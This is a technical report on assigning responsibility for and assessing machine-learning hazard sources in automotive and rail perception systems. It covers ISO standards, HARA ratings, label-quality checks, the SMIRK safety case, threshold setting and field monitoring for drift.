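Schnitzer and colleagues combine the list with a process that a team repeats at every stage. Domain experts and data scientists first go through the hazards that can arise at that stage and cross out those that do not apply, giving a reason for each. For each remaining hazard, the team decides how to assess it and what result is acceptable. The criteria should reflect the consequences of an error, since a missed case matters more in medicine than in sorting job applications. If a result is not acceptable, data scientists and domain experts choose a remedy, apply it and assess the hazard again. They also check whether the remedy has made another hazard worse. If they cannot reach an acceptable result, they have to alert the developer and add other safeguards.

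Domain experts, data scientists and business representatives set the acceptance criteria. For a car, a safety engineer should join them, because the others may not know how a perception error leads to harm.

The researchers illustrated the process with a network that detects a dangerous type of ground fault in power grids. They simulated the team's decisions by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for four hours, and worked through four of the hazards. They ruled out discriminative bias immediately because the data consisted only of voltages and currents. The exercise suggests that people can follow the process, but the researchers did not measure whether it makes a system safer.

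### A responsibility table for the fourteen sources

The table below is original to this report and does not come from a standard or published study. It combines the five roles with the idea that a second person should review the work.

Each source has only one accountable person, the lead of the group named in the third column. This lead can spend money on the problem, delay a release and sign for the result. The person who checks the work must not report to the lead. An "assessor" is a qualified person from outside the project.

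| Source | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Checks independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited specifiability of the ODD | System | System | Data, ML, safety | V&V |
| Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Data | System | ML, safety | V&V |
| Distribution shift over time | Data | Safety | System, ML | V&V |
| Leakage | Data | V&V | ML | Safety |
| Insufficient label quality | Data, with the labelling supplier | Data | ML, safety | V&V |
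| Data bias | Data | Safety | System, ML, affected groups | V&V |
| Domain mismatch | Data | System | ML | V&V |
| Idiosyncrasies of model building | ML | ML | Data, V&V | ML engineer from another team |
| Uncertainty quantification challenges | ML | ML | System | V&V |
| Brittleness | ML | ML | System, safety | V&V |
| Incomprehensibility | ML | Safety | V&V | Assessor |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | System, ML, safety | System | Data, V&V | Assessor |
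| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | V&V | Safety | System, ML | Assessor |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | V&V | V&V | System, data | Safety |

ML and data engineers do at least part of the work on eleven sources, but their leads are accountable for only four, because someone else often makes the decision that matters. Data engineers can count the images that show rain at night, but only system engineers can remove rain at night from the ODD. The V&V lead is accountable for leakage because the V&V group should hold the test set that developers never receive. Nobody can remove incomprehensibility completely, so the safety lead has to build a safety case that does not depend on understanding the network.

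In a small company, one person can have several roles as long as nobody checks their own work. A company with only two or three engineers may therefore need to hire an outside reviewer. The "consulted" column should stay short because consultation takes time. According to *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), which examines the semiconductor industry, communication duties can draw effort away from development.

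Three rows are harder to justify than the others.

#### Data bias

Schnitzer and colleagues place discriminative data bias at the system level, which would make the developer responsible. Data engineers can count the children and wheelchair users in the data and add more images of them. But they should not decide alone how much more often the detector may miss children than adults. They may also be unable to remove the cause. If the detector misses children because they appear small in the image, the car may need a better camera or a lower speed.

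The accountable person therefore needs influence over more than the data, and the safety lead comes closest to having it. But a safety lead does not work with the images every day and may hear about a problem late. To prevent this, before every release the data engineers can report the number of people in each group, and the V&V engineers can report the miss rate for each group. The team should also consult members of the affected groups, who may know of situations that nobody in the company has thought of.

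#### Misalignment

Abrecht and colleagues say that system, safety and ML engineers have to address this source together. But if all three are accountable, each can assume that another has noticed the gap.

The table lists the system lead because the other groups work from the specification. The system lead can also restrict the function if the network cannot meet the specification. Because the specification comes from the system lead's own group, an assessor from outside the project checks it. ML engineers can help by writing down every assumption they had to make because the specification was incomplete.

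#### Distribution shift after release

The people who built the network are available to maintain it before release, but afterwards they move to other projects. The first people to notice a change may then work in customer service, a garage or a fleet operator's control room. Making the developer responsible only works if the company keeps a developer on the product after release.

In the power grid example, Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing new data with the training data at fixed intervals. Data engineers can do the same with camera data, but someone has to decide what to do when the difference is large. The accountable safety lead should therefore be a named person in the part of the company that looks after vehicles in use. That person needs a budget for new images and labels, and the authority to restrict the ODD or switch the function off. The handover should happen before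 release, so that the source always has an owner.

### What the standards require

#### Safety managers and independent checks

ISO 26262 requires a safety manager, who plans and coordinates the safety work, and a safety plan, which records who does what and when. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) counts both among the standard's fundamental concepts, along with "confirmation measures". Confirmation measures are reviews of important documents, audits of the process and an assessment of whether the product has achieved functional safety.

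The standard grades how independent the people who carry out these measures must be, with stricter grades for more serious hazards. At the lowest grades, the person only has to be someone other than the author. At the next grade, the person must be from outside the team and report to a different superior. At the highest, the person must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release.

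Most confirmation measures do not apply to a function that ISO 26262 rates as "QM", but Abbaspour and colleagues show that its functional insufficiencies can still make it hazardous. In their example of hands-off driving outside the permitted roads, a company that relied on ISO 26262 alone might have no independent reviewer for the perception system. The checks in the table should therefore apply whatever the rating.

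#### Agreements between carmaker and supplier

Carmakers buy many of their components, including perception systems. When companies share safety-related development, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement. The agreement names the safety manager on each side, divides the activities between the companies and lists the documents they will exchange.

Such agreements developed around faults in hardware and conventional software. A purchased network raises further questions, because the carmaker usually knows the ODD and receives the reports from the road, while the supplier has the training images and the network's parameters. The two companies should at least settle the following points:

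- who may inspect the training images and labels
- who keeps the final test set, and how often the supplier may receive a score on it
- which changes each side must announce, such as a new lens or a retrained network
- how images of failures get from the road to the supplier, and who pays for labelling them
- who maintains the network if the supplier stops selling it

The carmaker cannot pass all responsibility to its suppliers. A practitioner quoted in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) said that a carmaker must prove it took due care, and that it is "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says".

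#### Duties after release

ISO 21448 requires a company to monitor its vehicles in the field. Abrecht and colleagues explain that this monitoring is meant to test whether the company's earlier risk estimate was correct and to reveal new risks that arise when the surroundings change.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety management for AI across the life cycle. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a company needs processes for monitoring the AI system in use and responding to unacceptable risks. It must also approve a modified AI system again before returning it to operation. A retrained pedestrian detector therefore needs new approval even if its architecture is the same. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for two-way links between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirements. If a label is wrong, these links should help an engineer find which safety requirement it affects and which lead to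 inform.

The standards describe these duties in detail but largely let each company decide which of the five roles should handle each source.

#### Duties under outside law

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider", the company that develops a high-risk AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) extracts 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. Only 27 directly concern sources of AI risk, while 40 concern processes and 20 concern documents. The Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's type-approval law, but the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. Trains and aircraft are in a similar position. The UN forum for vehicle regulations has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems, based on a safety management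 system, a safety case and monitoring in use. The forum planned to vote on it in June 2026, so manufacturers should check the current text and whether the countries where they sell apply it.

### What happens in practice

Interviews and workshops suggest that many organisations have not assigned these responsibilities clearly. Most of these studies are small, and the automotive ones come mainly from Sweden and other European countries.

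Borg and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts. In 2017 they also surveyed 49 practitioners from safety-critical industries, including 20 from automotive and 14 from aerospace. Only 10 of the 49 believed their organisation was well prepared for machine learning in safety-critical systems. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it. Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through contacts and LinkedIn, and the survey is now nine years old, so these figures do not show how well prepared companies are today. The workshops also raised the question of what accuracy a specification should require from a network, which comes up again in later studies.

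#### Sources between two teams

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. They found that data scientists and software engineers had particular difficulty dividing up the requirements, negotiating the quality and quantity of training data, and combining the model with the rest of the product.

Two of the organisations divided the work very differently. One had a single team of eight building a health product for a government client. Its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated, and the team heard from the client only when something went wrong. Such a team would probably discover a distribution shift through a failure. The other organisation had a small product team and bought its model from four data scientists at another company. The product team supplied the data, and the outside team trained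 and deployed the model. With this arrangement, it is less obvious who should notice a mismatch between the training data and the data in use.

Nahar and colleagues recommend documenting responsibilities and interfaces clearly. Their study was not specifically about safety, and they interviewed few managers and no dedicated data experts, so it provides little evidence of how data engineers see these problems. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim et al., 2024) describes another study in which tension and poor communication between the two groups delayed production.

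Safety engineers can have trouble getting the information they need. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people about how their organisations analyse hazards. A systems engineer said that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they did not consider systems engineers "technical enough". At another organisation, a designer was usually absent from hazard discussions because his job title did not include "AI". Such a designer might have known how drivers misunderstand the function.

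Tight schedules and manual tools add to the problem. One interviewee had developed a new hazard analysis method, but the company found it too complicated for its schedule, although it liked the thinking behind it. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets and had to update them by hand as the system changed. Some organisations preferred not to look for hazards at all, to avoid being blamed for knowing about them. One company paid a bonus to employees who had reported a possible failure, but only if the failure later occurred. Rewarding reports that lead to a correction would make more sense, because employees would still be paid when the correction prevented the failure.

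Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people to get these eight interviews, and suspect that the subject was too sensitive for some of the others. The people who agreed may work for more open organisations than those who did not. The interviews also covered several industries, so they show what can go wrong but not how common it is among carmakers.

A source can also go unhandled because it involves several teams, even when everyone communicates well. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for a system that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. One requires the car to update its map from a central server at least every 24 hours. If the update fails, the car must not drive in full autonomy until it gets one or confirms its limits with a suitable offline map. The perception team cannot meet this requirement alone if another department runs the server. A company can reduce this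 problem by listing the events that oblige one team to inform another. For domain mismatch, these would include a new lens, a different mounting height and an update to the image-processing software. The team making the change should have to notify the accountable lead before the change reaches any car.

#### Labels bought from outside

Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, in seven groups. They discussed the results at a workshop with 25 practitioners, five of whom had also been interviewed. Companies increasingly buy their labels from outside, often without clearly specifying what they want. One interviewee worried less about boxes that were two pixels off than about objects whose labelled class changed from one image to the next. Hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same instructions differently. The workshop participants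 voted consistency the most pressing problem with annotations.

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, trace such errors through the supply chain. They interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. Requirements often changed or lost detail on their way from the carmaker to the annotators, who did not always know what the labels were for. One interviewee described a project that used a list of classes from the United States with no entry for trams. Another reported guidelines 140 pages long. Without a way to report recurring errors back, annotators repeated them.

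*RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds details about money. One expert said manual checks were cut from 10% of the labels to 5%. Another said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have.

The effect of such a cut depends on what the checks are for. Suppose a supplier delivers 100,000 labels, of which 2% are wrong. A random check of 10,000 labels estimates the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, and a check of 5,000 to within about 0.4. For the delivery as a whole, the cut makes little difference. Now suppose that 200 of the labels are for wheelchair users and that 20% of these are wrong. The larger check includes about 20 of them and the smaller one about 10. The chance of finding no error among them is

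larger check: 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%  
smaller check: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The buyer can avoid this by having somebody check all 200, which adds only about 4% to the smaller check. The contract should therefore set separate checks for rare and vulnerable groups, as well as an overall error rate. It should also tell annotators what the network will do and let them ask questions. The carmaker's data lead remains accountable, because the annotation company cannot know which errors are dangerous unless somebody explains what the network is for.

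Buying labels or networks to a fixed specification may not work, because Heyn and colleagues found that developers discover what data they need, and even the final ODD, as they work. Some carmakers therefore look for a partner with whom they can adjust the work without renegotiating the contract each time. One interviewee's company had deliberately chosen neither the cheapest supplier nor the most accurate one. This flexibility makes accountability harder, since informal changes are easy to forget. The partners should record each change to the labelling rules and which version they used for each image.

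#### Developers who set their own test thresholds

One person Heyn and colleagues interviewed received very abstract requirements from customers, such as never missing a pedestrian. No camera network can achieve this, so the interviewee broke the demand into feasible requirements for each component. Suppliers also reported that carmakers pushed them for better-defined quality metrics, which the suppliers found hard to provide.

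A developer who has to choose a threshold knows what the network can do and may be tempted to choose one it will pass. The detector in the earlier example finds 97% of all pedestrians but only 90% of those within braking distance. It passes if the developer requires 95% of all pedestrians, but would fail if safety engineers required 99% of those within braking distance. The developer may have acted in good faith, because nobody had said that distance mattered.

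To avoid this, system and safety engineers should set the thresholds before anyone sees the test results, and ML engineers should advise on what is achievable. The engineers in a train project set their thresholds jointly. Setting thresholds in advance is harder when the team is still discovering what the system can do, and some will have to change. Whoever proposes a change should not also approve it. The record should show the old value, the new one, the reason, and whether the team already knew the network's score. If the network cannot reach a threshold that safety requires, the system lead has to restrict the function, add another sensor or delay the release.

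## Rating each source and showing that it is controlled

After a team has found its hazard sources and given each an owner, it must decide which to work on first and when to stop working on each. Carmakers have an established procedure for setting priorities, but no comparable procedure exists for deciding that a source is under control.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 calls its procedure hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers describe a hazardous event, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and rate it on three scales. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the classes:

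| Scale | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity: how badly people could be hurt | S0 no injuries, S1 light to moderate, S2 severe but probably survivable, S3 survival uncertain |
| Exposure: how likely the situation is | E1 very low, E2 low, E3 medium, E4 high |
| Controllability: whether people could still prevent the harm | C0 controllable in general, C1 simply, C2 normally, C3 difficult or impossible |

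A lookup table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Level D requires the strictest development process and level A the least strict. When all three ratings are 1 or above, adding their digits gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means "QM" (quality management).

An event with severity 3 and controllability 3 therefore gets D at exposure 4 but only B at exposure 2. The level is lower only because the situation is rarer, since the injuries would be equally severe and equally hard to avoid.

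Lowering a hazard's rating because it arises only in a rare situation suits broken parts better than it suits networks. If a fault appears once in a million hours, independently of a situation that takes up 1% of driving, the two coincide about once in 100 million hours. A network's weakness, however, is always present, and the rare situation triggers it. If the network fails for half of the time spent in that situation, it fails for one in every 200 hours of driving. Both events can receive the same ASIL, because none of the three scales covers how often the component fails.

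Dividing situations finely lowers the ratings further. Suppose a team assigns E2 to situations that take up less than 1% of driving and E3 to those between 1% and 10%, and lists 50 unusual kinds of pedestrian encounter that each take up 0.1%. With severity 3 and controllability 3, each kind is rated level B. Together they take up 5% of driving, so rated as a single situation they would be E3 and level C. The long tail consists of such situations, so a team should rate the general event, "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian", before it rates the variants.

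#### How far experts agree

The ratings depend on judgement. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 3,000 industrial hazard analyses of a single malfunction, unintended drive force. Two safety engineers reviewed each analysis separately and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The two engineers were checking existing ratings for a well-understood malfunction, so engineers who rate a new perception system from scratch may agree less often.

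Wu and colleagues also had nine AI models rate the cases. The best scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every integrity level equal weight. More dangerously, the models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C, and to 41.0% when they had to write out their reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but a team that uses one should have a person check every QM rating, because an event wrongly rated QM may get no further attention.

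### Rating the limitations of a network

Pavlitska and colleagues applied HARA to the five limitations on Sämann's list, for cars that can drive without constant human supervision. They combined it with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the cybersecurity equivalent, which rates an attack by its impact and feasibility. The table gives one of their threats for each limitation.

| Limitation | Safety hazard | Security threat | Security risk |
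|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions | An attacker puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency | The output arrives too late for the car to brake or steer | Flickering lights slow the network down | Medium |
| Explainability | Nobody can validate or debug the network, which hides its failures | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
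| Plausibility | Impossible outputs trigger wrong manoeuvres | An attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Robustness | Manipulated input leads to a crash or a missed detection | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | High |

They conclude that priorities depend on the point of view. Lack of plausibility, for instance, matters relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker can exploit it.

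The entry for explainability doesn't fit HARA, which rates events in which somebody could get hurt. Pavlitska and colleagues treat explainability as a separate hazard and give it the worst controllability rating, C3, on the grounds that the driver is unaware of the malfunction. Yet they also describe it as "not directly hazardous". A lack of explainability leads to injury only through some other weakness, such as a tendency to miss wheelchair users. It would be more consistent for the team to rate the missed pedestrian instead, and then require stronger test evidence because it cannot inspect the network's reasoning. The same applies to other sources that mainly hide weaknesses, such as leakage.

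The controllability ratings are also based on different assumptions about the driver. Robustness is rated C3 because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on, while plausibility is rated C2 because the driver may regain control. A car without a driver would need C3 for both.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The ratings are useful as a first ranking, but a single limitation can cause many events. For example, a network that generalizes poorly might miss a child or misread a parking sign. A team should therefore rate events at the vehicle level, trace each one to its sources, and give each source the highest rating among its events.

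### What a QM rating leaves out

Abbaspour and colleagues warn that a QM-rated component can still be hazardous, using the example of hands-off driving on the wrong road. That event is rated S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and give QM. On a type of road the car often uses, the same event would be rated E4 and get level B.

Under ISO 21448, whether engineers need to assess the remaining risk does not depend on exposure. Abbaspour and colleagues state the condition for an assessment inconsistently, once requiring both severity and controllability to be above zero and once requiring either one. The first version makes more sense, because an event that injures nobody needs no further measures.

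A perception team should therefore keep QM-rated events on its list and record both results. Otherwise the events dropped from it will mostly be rare ones, for which the network has had the fewest training examples.

### From a source to evidence: the driverless train

A rating sets a source's priority but doesn't specify what to do about it. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe a method for getting from a broad source such as "inaccurate data labels" to evidence that an assessor can check. They demonstrate it on the track detector of a driverless regional train from the German research project safe.trAIn. The detector is a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track.

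The method has four steps:

1. Choose the relevant sources. For the train, the starting point is the list in *AI Hazard Management*. "Problems with synthetic data" drops out if the project uses no synthetic data.
2. Break each source into goals. The team continues until it reaches something measurable. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a team can measure how well the detector copes with droplets on the lens.
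3. Write verifiable requirements. Each must have a yes-or-no answer. Some contain a number. Others require a judgement, for example that a certain number of independent experts have approved the reasons for a design choice.
4. Apply metrics and mitigations until the evidence meets every requirement.

The results go into a table with a row for each combination of source, life cycle stage, requirement and measure. An engineer responsible for data collection can filter the table for that stage.

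#### Following inaccurate labels to the evidence

Wrong labels can train the detector to misidentify what counts as a track. For example, one annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. Schnitzer and colleagues set three goals: a sound labelling process, measured label accuracy with a known effect on the network, and automatic detection of wrong labels. They specify no thresholds, so the values in the last column are only illustrations.

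| Goal | Requirement | Evidence | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound process | Labelling follows quality guidelines | Documented guidelines and process | – |
| Sound process | Annotators know the guidelines | Results of a knowledge test | 90% correct |
| Accuracy and effect | People review more than a set share of the labels | Review report | 10% |
| Accuracy and effect | Inaccurate labels barely change performance | Comparison of two trained networks | Difference of at most 0.02 |
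| Automatic detection | People correct or remove every image with a low label score | List of flagged images and decisions | Score below 0.7 |

For the comparison, engineers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on labels they have deliberately made worse. They test both on the same accurately labelled images. They measure performance as the overlap between prediction and label, calculated as for bounding boxes. If the copies score 0.900 and 0.885, the difference of 0.015 meets the requirement. The result applies to the real detector only if that detector has the same training setup.

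The automatic check uses confident learning, a technique that compares labels with a model's predictions to estimate which labels are wrong. Correcting a flagged image's label is safer than removing the image, because the check may flag images that are difficult for the model, and removing them would make the dataset easier.

Two of these requirements can be met while the labels are still bad. Schnitzer and colleagues accept a report that people reviewed the required share of the labels. A team could review 10% of the labels, find errors in a third of them, correct those and pass, although the other 90% would presumably have the same error rate. The requirement should also set a maximum error rate for the reviewed labels.

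The comparison of networks also shows only that the detector tolerates the kind of error the engineers introduced. If they shift the edges of the track at random, they learn nothing about the effect of annotators consistently leaving out the track at switches. Schnitzer and colleagues regard such systematic errors as the greater danger, so the altered labels should imitate mistakes that reviewers have found. Two copies of the network can also differ by chance, so a team should train several of each kind before trusting a difference of 0.015.

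The method requires the detector to perform about equally well on real and synthetic images. It also requires the activity of the detector's internal units to be similar for both, which can expose a network that reaches the same score on both kinds of image in different ways.

#### Robustness, and leaving out attacks

From the description of the ODD, Schnitzer and colleagues derive six groups of conditions: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The detector has to reach a separate threshold in each condition *i*:

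performance on Dᵢ ≥ vᵢ

where Dᵢ is a set of images showing the condition and vᵢ is its threshold, which should reflect how likely and how severe the condition is. A team might require 0.85 in light rain, which is common, and accept 0.75 in dense fog if the train slows down there. (These values are also illustrative.) Real images of many conditions are scarce, so engineers alter real photographs, and then have to show that the altered images are realistic enough. A further requirement covers conditions that nobody listed. The team searches for changes that make the detector fail, and tests it on the examples found.

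Adversarial attacks require no test, only a written argument that they are irrelevant, which a team with safety, AI and domain expertise must approve. Schnitzer and colleagues omit testing because the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and because researchers doubt the benefit of testing and hardening networks against attacks.

The first reason could be valid, since a team has to set limits and a written argument for them is better than none. But it depends on facts that can change, such as who can get near the track and whether instructions for an attack are circulating. Pavlitska and colleagues rated comparable attacks on cars as a high risk. Trains and cars differ, but the contrast shows how much a rating depends on who does it. The second reason is weak, because a poor defence does not make an attack less likely. A safety case that excludes attacks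 should name the security specialist who agreed to this and the events that would reopen the question.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

Schnitzer and colleagues work through three hazard sources for one component but give no test results. The best place to see a safety case with all its numbers is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022). SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its developers published the software, the data and the whole safety case.

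They started from the vehicle instead of from a list of sources. They followed AMLAS, a University of York process that starts with the system's safety requirements and produces 34 documents and other items of evidence. In a hazard workshop, they identified two dangers. The car may fail to detect a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake without reason, which can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

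When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that look unlike the training data, to prevent needless braking. The operational design domain (ODD) is narrow: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

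The table shows the main results on images reserved for independent verification.

| Requirement | Limit used | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

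(The first two rows are shares of all images, including some without a pedestrian.)

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector reduced this hazard, cutting false detections from 330 to 23, but it worsened another by rejecting many real pedestrians. Misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. The safety case still passed because its limits allowed that many misses.

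Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Their own figures give reasons for doubt:

- The written requirement for sequences says that 99% of them must have no more than one miss. That allows 1% to fail, but the evaluation used 3%. The complete system, at 2.3%, passes the limit in the table and fails the one in the text.
- The system found only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians. They appear in about 0.5% of the images, so they hardly affect the average. The network alone missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and also 165 partly hidden ones, which suggests that these were largely the same cases.
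- The verification set has 208,884 images but only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The number of images says little about how the network would handle other people.

Borg and colleagues list the partly hidden pedestrians in a log of known errors and describe the result as expected. A separate requirement for these pedestrians would have forced a decision about them.

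In 25 simulated encounters, the car braked every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. The test counted as a pass because the requirement was to start braking. Avoiding a collision may have been physically impossible. If so, the safety case should list the encounters in which the system cannot prevent one.

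SMIRK is still a useful example, because outsiders can find these problems only when developers publish everything, as SMIRK's did and few companies do. It also shows why a collection of evidence is not enough. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the safety case as a whole from the argumentation within it, which has to explain how each document helps to show the absence of unreasonable risk. In SMIRK, that explanation is weakest where it has to justify treating a number as good enough.

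### Where thresholds come from

SMIRK's 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was feasible and suited their system, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Schnitzer and colleagues say no single solution exists for setting thresholds, and leave the choice to a team of experts.

ISO 21448 offers starting points for setting risk limits for the vehicle as a whole. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles: the new system should be at least as good as the one it replaces, its benefits should outweigh its new risks, its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or it should add almost nothing to people's natural risk of death. These principles can lead to different limits, and none is stated in terms of a network's miss rate.

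*Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) presents a method for closing this gap by breaking acceptable risk down into performance targets for each network. A simplified calculation shows the idea. If *r* is the acceptable number of harmful collisions per hour, *e* the number of pedestrians per hour for whom the car must brake, and *h* the share of misses that lead to harm, the highest acceptable miss rate is

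m = r / (e · h)

If one collision occurs in 10 million hours, one such pedestrian appears every ten hours, and 1% of misses lead to harm, then the miss rate per encounter, *m*, is 0.0000001 / (0.1 × 0.01), or one in 10,000. All three inputs are invented. By the rule of three, a team would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to support this figure.

The result is only as accurate as its inputs. If the radar fails in the same rain as the camera, so that 10% of misses lead to harm, the limit drops to one in 100,000. The limit is also per encounter, so it isn't directly comparable to SMIRK's 7%, which is per image.

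Precise numbers can also conflict. Abbaspour and colleagues propose example requirements for a module that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. The module must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate its confidence at least five times a second, and at that minimum rate it produces 180,000 results in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, the 99% requirement allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other allows only one.

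They also give an example of a target for the whole vehicle, at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The system then meets the target only if no more than one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event, and this needs evidence. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest treating the first thresholds as guesses, measuring the remaining risk in tests, and tightening the thresholds until the risk is low enough.

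### When is a source sufficiently controlled?

No formula answers this question. Borg and colleagues note that Willers and colleagues called it an open question in 2020. Later work has improved how teams argue about it, but answering it still requires judgement.

One way to improve the argument is to look for reasons it might be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, an approach that records these reasons as "defeaters". A team must refute each defeater or openly accept it as residual risk. For the claim that the track detector tolerates droplets on the lens, a defeater could be that the test images show only artificial droplets. The team could respond by testing the detector on a few hundred photographs taken through a wet lens.

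This lets a team stop once it has met the thresholds and answered every serious objection. But people who want to release a product may not look very hard for objections. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the handling of defeaters among the approach's unsolved problems. They try to make the search more complete by considering people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings at each stage of development.

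Another difficulty is that a supplier may update a model after approval without the system owner's control, so the approved version may no longer be the one in use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, and their safety case templates include patterns for updates and for decisions based on thresholds. The templates cover AI in general, and the case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so a carmaker would have to adapt them.

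Controlling every source on a list does not prove that the car or train is safe. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this about their method, which neither guarantees safety nor estimates the probability of harm. Something may get lost when a team breaks a broad source into goals, the list may be incomplete, and sources can combine. For example, a detector might meet its threshold for wheelchair users in clear weather and its threshold for walking pedestrians in rain, yet miss most wheelchair users in rain.

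The requirements are still worth writing because they show an assessor exactly what the team checked and where it stopped. But the safety case also needs tests of the complete vehicle and data from its use. For each source, the team should record the threshold and where it came from, the results for the groups and conditions most at risk, the objections it accepted, and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a new lens, a retrained network or a single unexplained missed detection on the road.

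## Tracing failures in use back to their sources

Most of the evidence in a safety case dates from before release, so the developer needs the field monitoring required by ISO 21448 to check that evidence against what happens on the road. The standard expects the developer to plan this monitoring before release. The monitoring should also reveal unknown triggering conditions and unexpected ways of using the function. If a risk is found to be unreasonable, the developer has to act, for instance by retraining the network, restricting the ODD or switching the function off.

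### Finding failures that leave no entry in the log

When a network misses a pedestrian, its output contains nothing about that pedestrian. Engineers therefore program cars to save a recording when something else suggests a problem, such as a driver braking suddenly or a radar detecting an object that the camera network did not.

Late detections are another useful signal. Suppose a network first reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead on a straight, open road, where the pedestrian was probably visible from 60 metres. At 50 km/h, the car takes 3.2 seconds to cover those 45 metres, so a camera recording ten frames per second has captured about 32 frames in which the network missed the pedestrian. Software can find these frames by tracking the pedestrian backwards through the video.

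This method cannot find people whom the network never detects, so a team also needs annotators to label a random sample of recordings. The team must also know the distance driven in each condition, because ten failures in a thousand kilometres of fog is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

### Detecting data drift

To detect drift without labelling every image, engineers can compare the mix of conditions in recent images with the mix in the development data. One common measure is the population stability index:

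D = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of category *i* in the development data and qᵢ its share now. If night images rise from 20% to 35%, D is 0.115. Analysts often investigate values above 0.1, so this change would attract attention.

Suppose e-scooter riders rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of the people a car encounters. D is only 0.006, although riders are five times as common. A simple count shows the change more clearly. Among 10,000 people, the team would expect about 10 riders, give or take 6, but it finds 50.

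The count is only correct if the riders are recognised. If a network classifies them all as pedestrians, the count will show no change, which is another reason to have people label a random sample.

Checking whether accuracy has fallen requires comparing the network's outputs with fresh, correct labels. Drift in the images is not proof of a fall, since the network may handle the new conditions, such as night, well. Accuracy can also fall without visible drift, for instance when a change in the law gives a familiar sign a new meaning.

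### From a crash back to a source

An investigation follows the causal chain in reverse, and each step needs its own test:

1. Save the sensor data, the network's outputs, the planned path, the software version and the driver's actions. A later update can make the failure impossible to reproduce.
2. Find the stage that failed. Engineers replace the recorded perception output with a correct description of the scene and rerun the planning software. If the car now brakes in time, perception was at fault. If it still does not, planning was at least partly at fault.
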